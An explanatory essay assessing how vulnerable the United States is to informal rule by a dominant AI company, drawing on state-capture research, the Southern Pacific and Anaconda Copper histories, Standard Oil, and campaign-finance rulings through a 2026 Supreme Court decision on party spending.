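# How vulnerable the United States is to informal rule by a dominant AI firm

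## What informal rule by a company means and what makes a country vulnerable to it

State capture occurs when private interests persistently shape a state's laws, decisions and enforcement for their own benefit. Informal rule is its extreme form, in which one firm holds no office but usually decides the public questions it cares about, while elections, courts and government departments formally remain in place. Researchers at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development developed the concept of state capture around 2000 to describe the former Soviet bloc. Other scholars have since applied it to Brazil, South Africa under Jacob Zuma and Hungary under Viktor Orbán, and the Rift Valley Institute's *State Capture in Africa* (2026) counts the United States among the countries where concerns about state capture have grown.

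*Tech oligarchs in the US* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, traces the political influence of the chief executives of American technology companies to the products and platforms they control as well as to the money they can give to campaigns. A dominant AI firm, one so far ahead in advanced AI that government and business have no adequate substitute for it, would have a great deal of leverage through its products. The American companies competing to develop advanced AI include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Whether one of them could informally steer the federal government depends on both the firm and the country, and the research on captured states is mostly about the country.

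### From lobbying to informal rule

A company is lobbying when it tells legislators how much a bill would cost it. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, regards this as useful to a democracy, because lawmakers cannot foresee every effect of a new law and the people it hurts can tell them. Lobbying starts to look corrupt when lobbyists offer money instead of evidence, or when the talks happen in private. The National Rifle Association is a familiar American example of ordinary lobbying, because people know that it represents gun owners and what it wants from Congress. Ismail, in *Is state capture coming to the United States?*, adds that lobbyists have traditionally tried to influence officials whom voters had already elected, and that large donors now try to influence the elections themselves.

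Capture of one regulator goes further. Dávid-Barrett uses Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition, under which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The textbook American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air fares and routes and admitted no new major carrier in the four decades before Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. That record shows that the established airlines benefited, but the definition also requires evidence that they deliberately brought this about, since negligence or an honest mistake can produce bad regulation too.

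State capture extends to the core powers of government: writing laws and constitutions, filling posts, handing out public money, and setting the conditions under which courts and newspapers work. In South Africa, the Gupta brothers, businessmen close to President Zuma, won dubious contracts from the state railway, electricity and arms companies. According to Dávid-Barrett, Zuma helped them partly because he needed protection after earlier scandals.

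Clear examples of informal rule by one firm over a whole country are hard to find. Odebrecht, the Brazilian construction company, came fairly close. Its internal hierarchy mirrored the government's, so that its chief executive negotiated with the president while his subordinates dealt with officials at their own level. But Odebrecht shared its influence with party leaders who took kickbacks and with banks and telecommunications firms that had similar arrangements, and it used that influence mainly to win overpriced contracts. There are closer cases in individual American states, above all California under the Southern Pacific railroad and Montana under Anaconda Copper.

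State capture need not involve bribery, although the original definition did. In *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) used "capture" only for firms that made private payments to officials to shape the rules. In *State Capture in Transition*, their later evidence to South Africa's commission of inquiry, Hellman and Kaufmann argued that capture is often legal, because an elite that shapes the law also shapes what the law forbids, and gave lobbying and campaign finance as examples. The broader definition matters for the United States because a company there can legally spend very large sums on politics. It also makes capture harder to recognise, since a criminal conviction can no longer serve as the marker.

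### Four tests

Informal rule means that a firm can choose officials, write or block rules, escape enforcement, and keep these powers when the governing party changes. It must be able to do all four on most of the issues that matter to it. A firm that can do only one or two might just be a strong lobby or have captured a single agency.

Repeated appointments of a firm's candidates over the opposition of other powerful people would be evidence that the firm chooses officials, as would repeated dismissals of officials who crossed it. Donations to winning candidates are much weaker evidence, because donors like to back likely winners. Failed nominees and hostile officials who keep their posts are evidence against this kind of control. The evidence on the Guptas is mixed. They allegedly had the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, dismissed and replaced with Des van Rooyen, but as Ismail recounts,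 public condemnation forced van Rooyen out after four days.

Disputes over rules are worth studying when the firm could have lost them. It is evidence of informal rule if the firm's own draft becomes law over the objections of rivals and organised critics, or if popular bills repeatedly fail wherever it objects. A law that passes and stays in force despite the firm's strong opposition is evidence against it. A victory that the whole industry or most voters wanted is weak evidence of one company's power. Writing rules is also a larger power than blocking them, because a firm that can only block cannot get the state to do anything new, and blocking is easy for everyone in a country with many veto points (institutions whose refusal can stop a policy).

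Enforcement is the hardest of the four to judge. A company that has not been fined may have captured the regulator, or it may have obeyed the law. Better evidence of capture is that agencies drop strong cases after the firm intervenes, or that prosecutors lose their jobs or budgets. In South Africa, the people who captured the state tried to discredit and weaken the tax authority. Dávid-Barrett attributes this to their fear that it would compare people's declared income with their spending. If the firm pays its penalties and obeys court orders, that is evidence against capture.

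The last test is whether a firm keeps its power when the government changes, which distinguishes informal rule from a leader's favour. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) describes a palace chef who said his menus hardly varied because "presidents come and go, but the list of dinner guests doesn't change." A firm passes if it keeps its access and continues to get its way under opposing parties. It fails if its contracts and friendly regulators disappear along with its patron, because its power depended on that patron. Russia's oligarchs failed even without a change of party. They captured the privatisations of the 1990s, and then Vladimir Putin took office and decided which of them would keep their share.

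All four tests require more than showing who benefited. Dávid-Barrett, again following Carpenter and Moss, asks for a mechanism of influence and evidence that it caused the outcome. Some mechanisms leave measurable evidence. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis* lists, among others, public banks lending more cheaply to politically connected firms. Other mechanisms leave almost no evidence, because officials who owe their jobs to a patron learn to anticipate what the patron wants without being asked.

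Some writers think American technology companies already rule informally. *US Big Tech and the US Government*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, says they have had the capacity to govern effectively behind the scenes since before Donald Trump's second term. That claim is about a group of companies. To show that one of them rules informally, someone would have to apply the four tests to that company specifically, including on issues where the others wanted something different.

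### What the firm survey found

The best-known measurements come from Hellman and colleagues, who used the 1999 Business Environment and Enterprise Performance Survey. Interviewers met managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries, with 125 to 150 firms in most countries and 550 in Russia.

The paper measures capture in two ways. For the country score, managers reported how much six practices had affected their own business: the sale of parliamentary votes, of presidential decrees, of criminal judgments and of commercial judgments, the mishandling of central bank funds, and illicit contributions to parties and campaigns. Hellman and colleagues took the share of firms that reported a significant effect from each practice and averaged the six shares. The countries fell into two groups of eleven. In the high-capture group, which included Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria and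 Latvia, more than a quarter of firms reported a significant effect. The low-capture group included Poland, Hungary, Estonia and Slovenia. The second measure identified "captor firms", which admitted to paying officials to influence the content of laws, decrees or regulations. Hellman and colleagues trusted the second measure more because the country score relies on managers' guesses about what other firms were doing.

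In high-capture countries, captor firms' sales grew nearly four times as fast as other firms' over three years, in raw averages. Hellman and Kaufmann later put it at more than twice as fast. Captors in these countries were also over five times as likely as other firms to say that their property rights had become more secure. But growth across the whole enterprise sector was about ten percentage points lower over the three years in the high-capture countries, and property was less safe for the average firm. In low-capture countries, captors' sales grew more slowly than those of firms that had paid nobody.

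As the paper acknowledges, growth may lead to the payments instead of resulting from them, because corrupt officials may pick out fast-growing firms and threaten them with hostile laws. The survey also captures only what managers were willing to admit. Still, the same conduct brought large rewards in one group of countries and none in the other, so the state's institutions seem to matter at least as much as the firm's ambition. Weak institutions also tend to persist. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, describe a vicious circle in which firms that profit from weak government use their influence to block the reforms that would strengthen it.

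A dominant AI firm would not much resemble the captors in this survey. Those were mostly new private companies with insecure property rights, which bought from the state what older competitors already had. The sample leaned towards small and medium-sized businesses and contained few firms as large as an oligarch's. Hellman and colleagues used a separate category, "influence", for firms that shaped the rules without paying officials. These were typically large incumbents with high market shares and long-standing ties to the state, and a leading AI supplier to the American government would belong among them. Influential firms also grew faster than others, and their advantage did not seem to depend on how captured the country was. The survey's reassuring finding that capture does not benefit firms where institutions are sound therefore applies to bribery, and does not clearly extend to the legal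 influence of a large incumbent.

### The conditions that recur

Dávid-Barrett's framework divides state capture into three areas: the formation of laws and policies, their implementation, and the institutions that hold power to account. To shape laws and policies, captors target elections, the constitution or the legislature. To control implementation, they target appointments, budgets and procurement, the last of which makes up about 30% of public spending in rich countries. To avoid being held to account, they try to disable the checks provided by judges, prosecutors, auditors, journalists, universities and campaign groups. Captors do not need every mechanism in every area. They choose according to local weaknesses and their own strengths, and several weaknesses recur.

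One source of vulnerability is a shortage of veto points, meaning institutions that can block a government's decisions. Orbán in Hungary and the Rajapaksa family in Sri Lanka both returned to office with majorities large enough to change the constitution, and used them at once. Orbán narrowed the constitutional court's jurisdiction and changed how judges are appointed. The Rajapaksa government removed the anti-corruption agency's power to open investigations and abolished the national procurement commission. South Africa kept more of its checks. Its Public Protector, an independent watchdog, produced the first rigorous accounts of the Guptas' dealings, and a judge-led inquiry then heard evidence in public.

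Personal control of the executive also makes a country vulnerable. Ismail (2025) says state capture is now understood as close collusion between the state, usually its executive branch, and a narrow group outside it. Where one person can hire and fire at will, a firm has only one person to win over. Some leaders keep officials in "acting" posts so that they have to go on proving their loyalty. But a president strong enough to hand the state to a company is also strong enough to take it back, as the Russian oligarchs learned. Dávid-Barrett finds that politicians, not businesses, appear to have driven capture in many recent cases. At the extreme, Belarus and Uzbekistan scored low on capture in the 1999 survey, probably because the state there was so dominant that private firms had little hope of capturing it.

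Weak party competition also makes capture easier. Post-communist countries with more frequent changes of government made far more progress with market reform, according to Hellman and Kaufmann, and capture was much lower where civil liberties were stronger. The 2000 paper estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could shrink the capture economy by 15 to 30 percentage points. These are correlations across 22 countries during an unusual period. The reasoning behind them is stronger. A firm that has invested in one party loses its investment when that party loses, and opponents who expect to govern have a motive to expose the firm.

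The evidence about firms without rivals is more limited. Hellman and colleagues remark that a single powerful monopoly could capture a state more thoroughly than a larger number of weaker firms bidding against each other, but they offer this as a point about measurement and their data do not test it. Dávid-Barrett makes the related observation that oil, banking and utilities are so central that whoever controls them can set the terms on which every other business operates. The Economist's *Bought and paid for* describes research from Italy which found that companies hire more politicians, and register fewer patents, as their market position strengthens. It seems reasonable to expect that a firm with no competitors would also have fewer well-funded opponents in politics, but this is an inference.

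Captors also try to control the press, because it can turn a private arrangement into an election issue. Governments have withheld advertising and broadcast licences from critical outlets, intimidated reporters and given contracts to media owners in return for friendly coverage. In Peru in the 1990s, the intelligence chief paid television owners far more than he paid judges. Dávid-Barrett adds a more recent weakness, which is that the people who still want to buy news outlets are more likely to have ideological reasons now that news is less profitable.

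### How far this applies to the United States

The United States divides power more than most countries do. Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Every two years, voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate, whose members serve six-year terms. A law needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The president runs the executive branch and chooses the heads of its departments and agencies, but the Senate must approve the senior appointments. Federal judges serve for life and can strike down laws and presidential orders. The 50 states have their own legislatures, governors, courts and chief legal officers. They run elections, including federal ones, and make their own laws unless valid federal law overrides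 them. Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. Two parties dominate, and private donors pay for most campaigning.

On paper, the United States is close to the opposite of Hungary in 2010, where one party won enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone. No American party has recently come near the majorities needed to do that, and a firm that wanted to rule would have to prevail in many places at once. The post-communist countries were also vulnerable because they were redistributing property while drafting the basic rules of their economies, so a well-placed firm could shape those rules in its own favor. This hardly applies to the United States, which set its basic economic rules long ago. AI is a partial exception, because much of the law that will govern it does not exist yet, and the companies with the most at stake also have the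 most expertise to offer the people drafting it.

Wealth and age have not prevented capture, however. Kaufmann's index of state capture covers 172 countries over almost three decades. Rich countries score worse on it, relative to poorer ones, than they do on conventional measures of corruption, and the gap is particularly wide in the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary. This undermines the assumption that a country with little bribery has little capture. An earlier analysis, based on a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries, also found more capture in the United States than in the Scandinavian countries, where it was low. Neither result shows that a single firm governs anything. The index relies on proxies, has margins of error, and counts politicians and parties as possible captors alongside businesses.

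Ismail, who writes from the South African experience, went further after the 2024 presidential election and saw evidence in the United States of two of Dávid-Barrett's three areas of capture, the shaping of rules and of their implementation. Much of that evidence was campaign money and Musk's closeness to the president-elect. On the four tests, those facts show access and an attempt to influence who holds office, but not whether the influence would last if the friendship ended. Ismail's warning about institutions is more persuasive. The damage to South Africa's tax authority began with partisan appointments and a restructuring in the name of efficiency, and Ismail doubts that formal hurdles such as Senate confirmation would prevent the same thing in Washington.

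The older studies are also of little help in understanding a state that depends on its supplier's products. *Infrastructural Capture*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, argues that the United States increasingly carries out essential functions through privately owned systems and platforms. A company that supplies these systems already has leverage through its contracts, without having to pay officials as the captor firms of 1999 did.

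Almost none of the comparative research addresses federalism, although the states are among the most important American safeguards. The cases do show that a federal structure doesn't guarantee protection. Brazil is a federation, and Odebrecht operated there at the national level. Canada is a rich federation with old institutions, yet construction companies in Quebec colluded to inflate municipal contracts and illegally financed political parties until an inquiry that began in 2011 uncovered the scheme. The Quebec scheme stayed within one province. If a company can take over part of a federation without taking over the whole, informal rule in American history is most likely to be found within a single state.

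## American precedents: the Southern Pacific in California and Anaconda Copper in Montana

By the traditional account, the Southern Pacific railroad dominated California politics from the 1870s until 1910. Anaconda Copper was politically powerful in Montana from about 1903 until the late 1950s. Historians disagree about how much either company controlled.

### The railroad in California

In the late nineteenth century, the Southern Pacific was the only practical way for many Californian farmers and merchants to get goods to market. Its freight rates mattered to almost everyone in the state, so the company had good reason to care who regulated them. Frank Norris fictionalized its political work in *The Octopus* (1901), in which an agent named S. Behrman handles the money and fixes elections. *Richard White on Frank Norris, The Octopus, and the Southern Pacific Railroad* describes Behrman as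 a composite of real men, including W. H. Mills, Creed Haymond and W. W. Stow, who looked after the company's interests in the 1880s and 1890s.

Party conventions gave these agents their best opportunity. Before 1910, delegates chose the candidates for state office, so an agent who won over blocs of delegates with free rail passes, jobs or cash could settle a nomination before the public had any say. In the best-known example, Abe Ruef, the political boss of San Francisco, helped James Gillett win the Republican nomination for governor in 1906. Gillett won the election, and Ruef later said that the railroad's chief lawyer had paid him for his delegates.

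The company was less successful at controlling the rules. In 1879 California adopted a constitution that created an elected railroad commission with power to set rates. In their letters about it, the managers went from near despair to guarded hope, according to White's notes in the Spatial History Project's *Railroaded*. Their hope was justified, because the commission did little to reduce rates over the next three decades, and critics accused two of the first three commissioners of serving the company. But the third, George Stoneman, opposed the railroad and won the governorship in 1882.

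The railroad refused to pay county taxes and won its case at the US Supreme Court in 1886. Stephen Field, the justice who had heard the earlier stages in California, was a friend of the railroad's president, Leland Stanford, which looks suspicious. Still, the case is better evidence of good lawyers than of a captured court, because the Supreme Court decided it on a narrow point about how the state had valued the railroad's fences, and Californians did not choose federal judges anyway.

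The Southern Pacific did best on two of the four tests, enforcement and surviving changes of party, since its agents worked inside both parties. Its record on choosing officials and writing rules is mixed. A hostile account from the time, *Story of the Session of the California Legislature of 1909*, describes a political "machine" in a legislature that defeated a proposal to let voters make laws directly. Yet the same legislature passed a law that let voters, rather than conventions, choose party candidates, and the railroad's most effective opponent won his nomination that way a year later.

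### Was the railroad an octopus?

The older account of the Southern Pacific came largely from the company's enemies. In his magazine history, *Winning an Empire and the Cost of the Winning* (1910), Charles Edward Russell promised to expose how the railroad made multimillionaires. Textbooks such as Macmillan's *Progressive Government* still date the railroad's dominance of state politics to the 1870s. As early as 1922, Stuart Daggett complained in his own history that most writers on the Southern Pacific had done little work with original sources and that some had set out to discredit the company.

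Richard Orsi, who worked through the company's archives for *Sunset Limited*, goes furthest in defending the Southern Pacific. He finds that the railroad saw its prosperity as tied to the region's, and promoted small farms, scientific agriculture and water conservation. This is a good argument against the image of a company that only plundered the state, but a weaker one about political power, because a company can help a state grow and still have too much say in who governs it.

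*Railroad Crossing* (Deverell 1994) falls between the two accounts. Deverell takes the grievances seriously but also studies how Californians fought the company and how its opponents built up the image of the octopus. One chapter covers the "free harbor fight" of the 1890s, when the railroad wanted federal money for a port at Santa Monica, where it controlled the waterfront. Business leaders in Los Angeles wanted the port at San Pedro, and San Pedro won. The dispute was important to the railroad, which fought hard, and a company that ruled California should have been able to win it.

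Hiram Johnson ran for governor in 1910 with the support of the Lincoln-Roosevelt League, a reform group within the Republican Party. W. W. Norton's *The Progressive Movement and Its Impact on California Politics* recounts that he campaigned on a single issue, the railroad's corruption of politics. *After 100 Years, It's Time To Stop Bashing The Railroad*, a 2011 opinion column in Fox and Hounds Daily, calls this spin, since the railroad's influence was already declining and all of Johnson's Republican rivals attacked it too. The column also points out that Johnson had the backing of oil companies, farmers, banks, grocers and manufacturers, all unhappy customers of the Southern Pacific. The railroad's near-monopoly gave it power over other businesses, but it also gave them a reason to combine against it.

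In 1911 Johnson and the new legislature strengthened the railroad commission, which became an effective regulator more than thirty years after it was created. Voters then gave themselves the power to pass laws (the initiative), veto laws (the referendum) and remove officials (the recall). The railroad remained a very large business, but it had lost its easiest ways of controlling nominations and regulators.

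### The shutdown of 1903

In 1899 a syndicate of Standard Oil executives bought Anaconda, the leading copper company in Butte, and placed it under a holding company called Amalgamated Copper. F. Augustus Heinze, a smaller mine owner, was suing Amalgamated over who owned Butte's richest ore, and he effectively controlled the two state judges who heard the cases. In October 1903 one of them awarded Heinze a valuable mine and, in effect, declared Amalgamated an illegal trust. Amalgamated responded by closing all its Montana operations except its newspapers.

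Jacobsen (1987), in *The Battle for Direct Legislation*, puts the number of people who lost their jobs at about 15,000. Snow (2003), in *From the Sixth Floor to the Copper Dome*, repeats a common estimate that four-fifths of the state's wage earners lost theirs. The two figures probably can't both be right, since Montana had about 240,000 people and 15,000 would be a small part of its workforce. By either estimate, the company had stopped much of the state's economy just before winter.

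Amalgamated demanded, as a condition of reopening, a special session of the legislature to pass a "fair trials" law, under which either side in a lawsuit could remove a judge by alleging bias. Governor Joseph Toole gave in and called the session. The company was so confident of the result that it reopened before the legislators met, according to the Verdigris Project's *Butte, America's Story Episode 33*. The legislature passed the law in December.

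This was blackmail, as several historians have called it, but the law already had support in the state. The legislature had passed a similar measure earlier that year, which the state supreme court struck down. The Butte miners' union supported the special session, and Heinze's hold over the judges was a real abuse. The episode is stronger evidence that Amalgamated could set the legislature's timetable than that it could control what the law said. It could set that timetable by withdrawing something the state could not replace, without having to bribe any members.

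The shutdown also provoked a reaction. Populists had been asking for the initiative and referendum since 1892, but the legislature had defeated the idea in every session from 1893 to 1903. Jacobsen shows that both major parties adopted it within a year of the shutdown. Seven of the eleven state senators who had voted against it in 1903 were up for re-election in 1904, and only one returned. The next legislature approved it unanimously, and voters added it to the state constitution in 1906.

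### Newspapers, governors and taxes

Marcus Daly, who built up Anaconda, founded the *Anaconda Standard* in 1889 and used it against a rival copper magnate, William A. Clark. The company later bought papers when it faced a political threat and sold them when the threat had passed. In the 1920s it gained influence over indebted papers by lending them money, and by 1929 it owned eight dailies outright, which had 55 to 60% of the state's newspaper circulation, according to Snow. The Montana Supreme Court's *Western Tradition Partnership, Inc. v. Attorney General* (2011) gives a figure of 90% of the press for an earlier period, but Snow's figure is safer because the court's comes from a popular history published in 1935.

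Anaconda's newspapers at first attacked the company's opponents, but from about 1930 they mostly ignored them. Dennis Swibold, a historian of the Montana press, describes the change in Distinctly Montana's *Montana's Copper Press*. The papers left out miners' deaths and the lung disease silicosis, and barely covered the campaigns of candidates who opposed the company. In the last years of Anaconda's ownership, fewer than 3% of their editorials dealt with state affairs. Company lobbyists carried press passes that got them onto the floor of the legislature.

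Snow reports a general belief that only one governor elected in Anaconda's lifetime, Sam Ford in 1940, was not the company's choice. But the company did not always like its choice. In 1920 both of its preferred candidates lost their primaries, and it supported the progressive Republican Joseph Dixon only to stop Burton Wheeler, whom it feared more. Dixon then tried to raise its taxes, and it helped drive him from office in 1924. Anaconda did much worse with the state's members of Congress. Thomas Walsh, Wheeler, James Murray, Mike Mansfield and Lee Metcalf all had long careers in the US Senate, although the company opposed each of them at some point.

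The company was better at blocking rules than at writing them, although it started with a very favourable tax rule. Montana's 1889 constitution taxed mines only on their net proceeds, which the owners calculated themselves. A legislative committee later found that mining brought in nearly twice as much as farming but paid 8.79% of the taxes on the state's industries, while farming paid 32.14%. Bills to change this failed in 1917. When Louis Levine, an economist at the state university, reached similar conclusions the following year, the university's chancellor refused to print his study and urged him not to publish it. Yet in 1924 voters approved a higher mine tax by initiative, the same day Dixon lost re-election.

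The company usually won fights over compensation for injured workers before they reached a vote. It helped to keep initiatives on the issue off the ballot in 1920, 1924, 1930 and 1952, largely by persuading people who had signed the petitions to withdraw their names. In 1930 a lawyer acting for Anaconda approached 40 of its employees who had signed. It was the first year of the Depression, so the lawyer hardly needed to threaten them, and 38 withdrew their names.

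There is less evidence on enforcement. K. Ross Toole, the historian most associated with the view that Anaconda ran Montana, wrote that the company extended its influence to judges, sheriffs and tax assessors, but Snow documents few cases in which officials dropped action against it. Anaconda may not have needed them to, since the tax rules already favoured it. The company easily passes the remaining test, because it worked comfortably with the Democrats until 1945 and with the Republicans after that.

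Snow concludes that Anaconda was the strongest force in Montana politics but not its dictator, because it depended on shifting alliances and faced serious challenges too often. Natelson (2012), in *Montana's Supreme Court Relies on Erroneous History in Rejecting Citizens United*, is more sceptical and lists the many reforms and politicians that the company failed to stop. Natelson also checked 21 newspaper references in Toole's doctoral thesis and found errors in 13. The article comes from a group that campaigned against Montana's limits on corporate spending, but even Natelson accepts that Anaconda was the state's most powerful single interest until about 1970. Anaconda came closer to informal rule than the Southern Pacific did. It usually got its way on the governorship and workers' compensation for decades, but it lost the 1924 tax fight, which it cared about as much as any other issue.

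### The law of 1912

In 1912, Montana's voters used their new initiative power to ban corporations from donating to candidates or spending money to support or oppose them. The ban lasted a century, but it did not end Anaconda's influence. Snow thinks the company may have come closest to complete dominance between 1914 and 1919, just after the ban took effect. Natelson notes that the law exempted newspapers, which were one of the company's main political tools. The law also did not cover lobbyists, loans to editors or pressure on employees.

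After *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that allowed corporations to spend independently on federal elections, three corporations challenged the Montana ban. The state's supreme court upheld it in 2011, arguing that Montana's history and cheap campaigns made it unusually vulnerable. The average candidate for the state House had raised only $7,475 in 2008, so a modest amount of corporate spending could decide a race. But the court's main examples of corruption were Clark's purchase of a US Senate seat and Heinze's influence over judges. Clark and Heinze were Anaconda's enemies, and neither example involved independent spending on elections.

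The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision 5–4 in *American Tradition Partnership, Inc. v. Bullock* (2012), without hearing oral argument. The majority held in a single paragraph that *Citizens United* applied to Montana too. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that Montana's experience cast "grave doubt" on the assumption that independent spending does not corrupt. States can no longer ban independent political spending by corporations, as Montana's voters did in 1912, though the Anaconda case suggests that such a ban does little on its own to restrain a dominant company.

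### How Anaconda's hold ended

Anaconda lost its political power in Montana gradually, not through a single election. In the early 1920s it bought a huge copper mine in Chile and the world's largest brass manufacturer, and Montana became a smaller part of its business. It stayed in state politics anyway, which Snow attributes to the Montana roots of its leaders. Federal labour reforms then weakened its position, and in 1934 it recognised its workers' unions for the first time since 1918. The unions became the base of a stronger liberal opposition after the Second World War.

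Cornelius Kelley, the last of Anaconda's old leaders, died in 1957, and two years later the company sold its newspapers to the Lee chain. Freeman writes in *Lee Enterprises, Don Anderson Explains Montana Newspapers* that Anaconda accepted $5.7 million and turned down higher bids because it wanted a buyer that would "give Montana a good press." By then the Montana Power Company, its former partner, was replacing it as the most powerful business in state politics. Anaconda's dominance had lasted more than fifty years after the shutdown, and it ended largely because the company's interests and leaders changed.

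### Why Standard Oil did not rule Washington

Standard Oil is the natural federal comparison, because some of its executives also controlled Amalgamated in 1903. At its peak, Standard refined about 90% of American oil. It gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign in 1896, and its executives gave $100,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's in 1904. Letters published in 1908 showed that the company had paid Joseph Foraker, a senator from Ohio, while he was in office.

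Standard Oil's political influence did not prevent its breakup. Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued in 1906, William Howard Taft's continued the case, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 companies. Standard had gained political access and perhaps time, since the antitrust law it broke had been passed in 1890, 16 years before the suit. But it could neither choose a president who would protect it nor stop Congress from tightening the rules against the secret railroad discounts that had helped it grow.

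Part of the explanation is that Standard had many opponents with power of their own. Independent oil producers wanted it broken up, and states including Ohio, Missouri and Texas took it to court. Ida Tarbell's exposé of the company began in 1902 in *McClure's*, a national magazine that Standard did not own. Anaconda's opponents had fewer places to turn for help, because Montana had a small population and one dominant industry. Some of the help they eventually got came from the federal government.

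The larger difference was probably that Amalgamated had more leverage, since it could paralyse Montana by closing its mines and smelters. Standard employed only a small fraction of American workers, and new producers in Texas were already reducing its share of the market, so a shutdown would have lost it customers without forcing the federal government to give in. A dominant AI firm might have leverage more like Amalgamated's.

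## Election money after Citizens United: what the law allows and what money buys

For fifty years the Supreme Court has treated spending on political speech much like speech itself, and on that basis it struck down Montana's ban on corporate election spending in 2012. An AI company or its founder can now put unlimited money into a federal race, as long as none of it goes to the candidate or pays for advertising planned with the candidate. It is less clear how much power the money buys. Experiments suggest that campaigning changes few votes in general elections and more in primaries, but a donor may also influence legislators just by threatening to spend.

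### How the limits fell

After the Watergate scandal, Congress capped what donors could give to candidates and what candidates and their supporters could spend. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the caps on giving and struck down the caps on spending. A large gift to a candidate may be a bribe or look like one, so Congress had a good reason to limit it. The justices thought supporters' own advertising was less dangerous, because the candidate doesn't control it and may not even benefit from it. They also rejected the idea that Congress may restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder, calling it "wholly foreign to the First Amendment."

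Companies gained little from *Buckley* because federal law had barred them from giving to candidates since 1907 and from spending independently on federal elections since 1947. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a case brought by a nonprofit corporation that wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton, the Court voted 5 to 4 to strike down the ban on independent spending. The majority reasoned that independent spending does not corrupt officials, and that speech does not lose its protection because the speaker is a corporation. The Court left in place the ban on companies' gifts to candidates. Two months later, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* made super PACs possible. A federal appeals court in Washington concluded that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can donations to a group that only spends independently.

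*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) removed the $123,200 cap on the total one person could give to all federal candidates, parties and committees over two years. It left in place the limits on gifts to each recipient. More important, Chief Justice John Roberts's controlling opinion allowed Congress to target only "quid pro quo" corruption, meaning the exchange of an official act for money. Under that definition, a donor who gains access to officials, or their gratitude, has not corrupted anyone. The definition therefore excludes most of the legal ways a firm can shape the rules.

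### The 2026 ruling on party spending

The U.S. Supreme Court's latest ruling in the series is *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*). On 30 June 2026, the justices voted 6 to 3 to strike down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, for example on a television advertisement that it plans with the campaign. The limit for a national party committee had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate, and from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. A 1996 ruling already allowed parties to spend unlimited amounts independently of their candidates (Mayer Brown, 2026).

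The Trump administration agreed with the Republicans who had sued, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend the limits, and the Democratic Party's national committees defended them too. Their main argument was that, without the limits, a donor who had given a candidate the legal maximum could get around it by giving much more to the party, which could then spend the money on that candidate.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote for the majority, thought other rules dealt with this adequately. The party decides which races to fund, so the donor cannot be sure where the money will go. If the donor earmarks the gift for a candidate, the law counts it towards the donor's limit for that candidate. Parties must also publish their donors' names, and the internet makes those records easy to search. Most states let parties coordinate freely with their candidates for state office, and the majority saw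 no evidence that this had led to corruption.

Defenders of the limits replied that earmarking is almost impossible to prove, and that a donor may simply expect the party to help a particular candidate. Kavanaugh answered that an expectation is not corruption and that weak enforcement is for the executive branch to fix. The Federal Election Commission is poorly equipped to fix it. The commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and opening an investigation takes four votes. In 2025 it lost so many members that it no longer had four to vote.

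Justice Elena Kagan dissented, with Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reports her view that parties can now serve as second chequebooks for campaigns, and that disclosure rules will not uncover deals made in private. It also reports that she contrasted the $7,000 a donor can give to one candidate with the $500,000 that, by her count, a donor can give to campaigns in all. A donor can reach that total by giving the maximum to many of a party's national and state committees, as *McCutcheon* allows.

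Kagan's argument about detection is the more convincing one. If a donor and a party never state their understanding, investigators will find little, so the absence of proven cases in the states does not show much. But the ruling probably matters less to a rich AI founder than the decisions of 2010, because a single wealthy donor can give a super PAC more than the Republican Senate and House committees together spent in coordination with candidates in the 2021–22 elections. The Senate committee spent about $15.5 million this way and the House committee about $8.3 million, according to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases.

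The Court's own decisions had also helped create the problem it was solving. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that parties had lost ground to outside groups since 2001. Those groups had grown largely because of *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025) argued in a brief that the justices' rulings over two decades had done harm, and that Congress should decide whether the party limits were still useful.

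### Where a company's or founder's money can go

If an AI company and its founder both want to help the same House candidate, the founder has more options, because the company still cannot give its own funds to a candidate or a national party.

| Route | Company's own funds | Founder's personal money | Do voters learn who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | Nothing | $3,500 per election | Yes |
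| National party committee, general account | Nothing | $44,300 a year | Yes |
| Super PAC | No limit | No limit | Yes, but the named donor may be another group |
| Politically active nonprofit | No limit | No limit | Usually not |
| Own independent advertising | No limit | No limit | Yes |

The two personal limits come from Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026). The primary and the general election count separately, which is how Kagan arrived at $7,000. Skadden also stresses that the ruling did not change the rules on coordination by anyone other than a party. If a company plans an advertisement with a candidate, the law still treats the cost as a gift to the candidate, which the company may not make. A company may also run a traditional political action committee, which collects voluntary donations from executives and shareholders and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election.

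Federal contractors may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs. This restriction would probably apply to a dominant AI firm, since a company the government depended on would almost certainly be a contractor. But the rule is easy to avoid. In 2014 the Federal Election Commission dismissed a complaint about Chevron's $2.5 million donation to a Republican super PAC, because a subsidiary held the federal contracts and the parent company had made the donation. A contractor's founder and investors may also give their own money.

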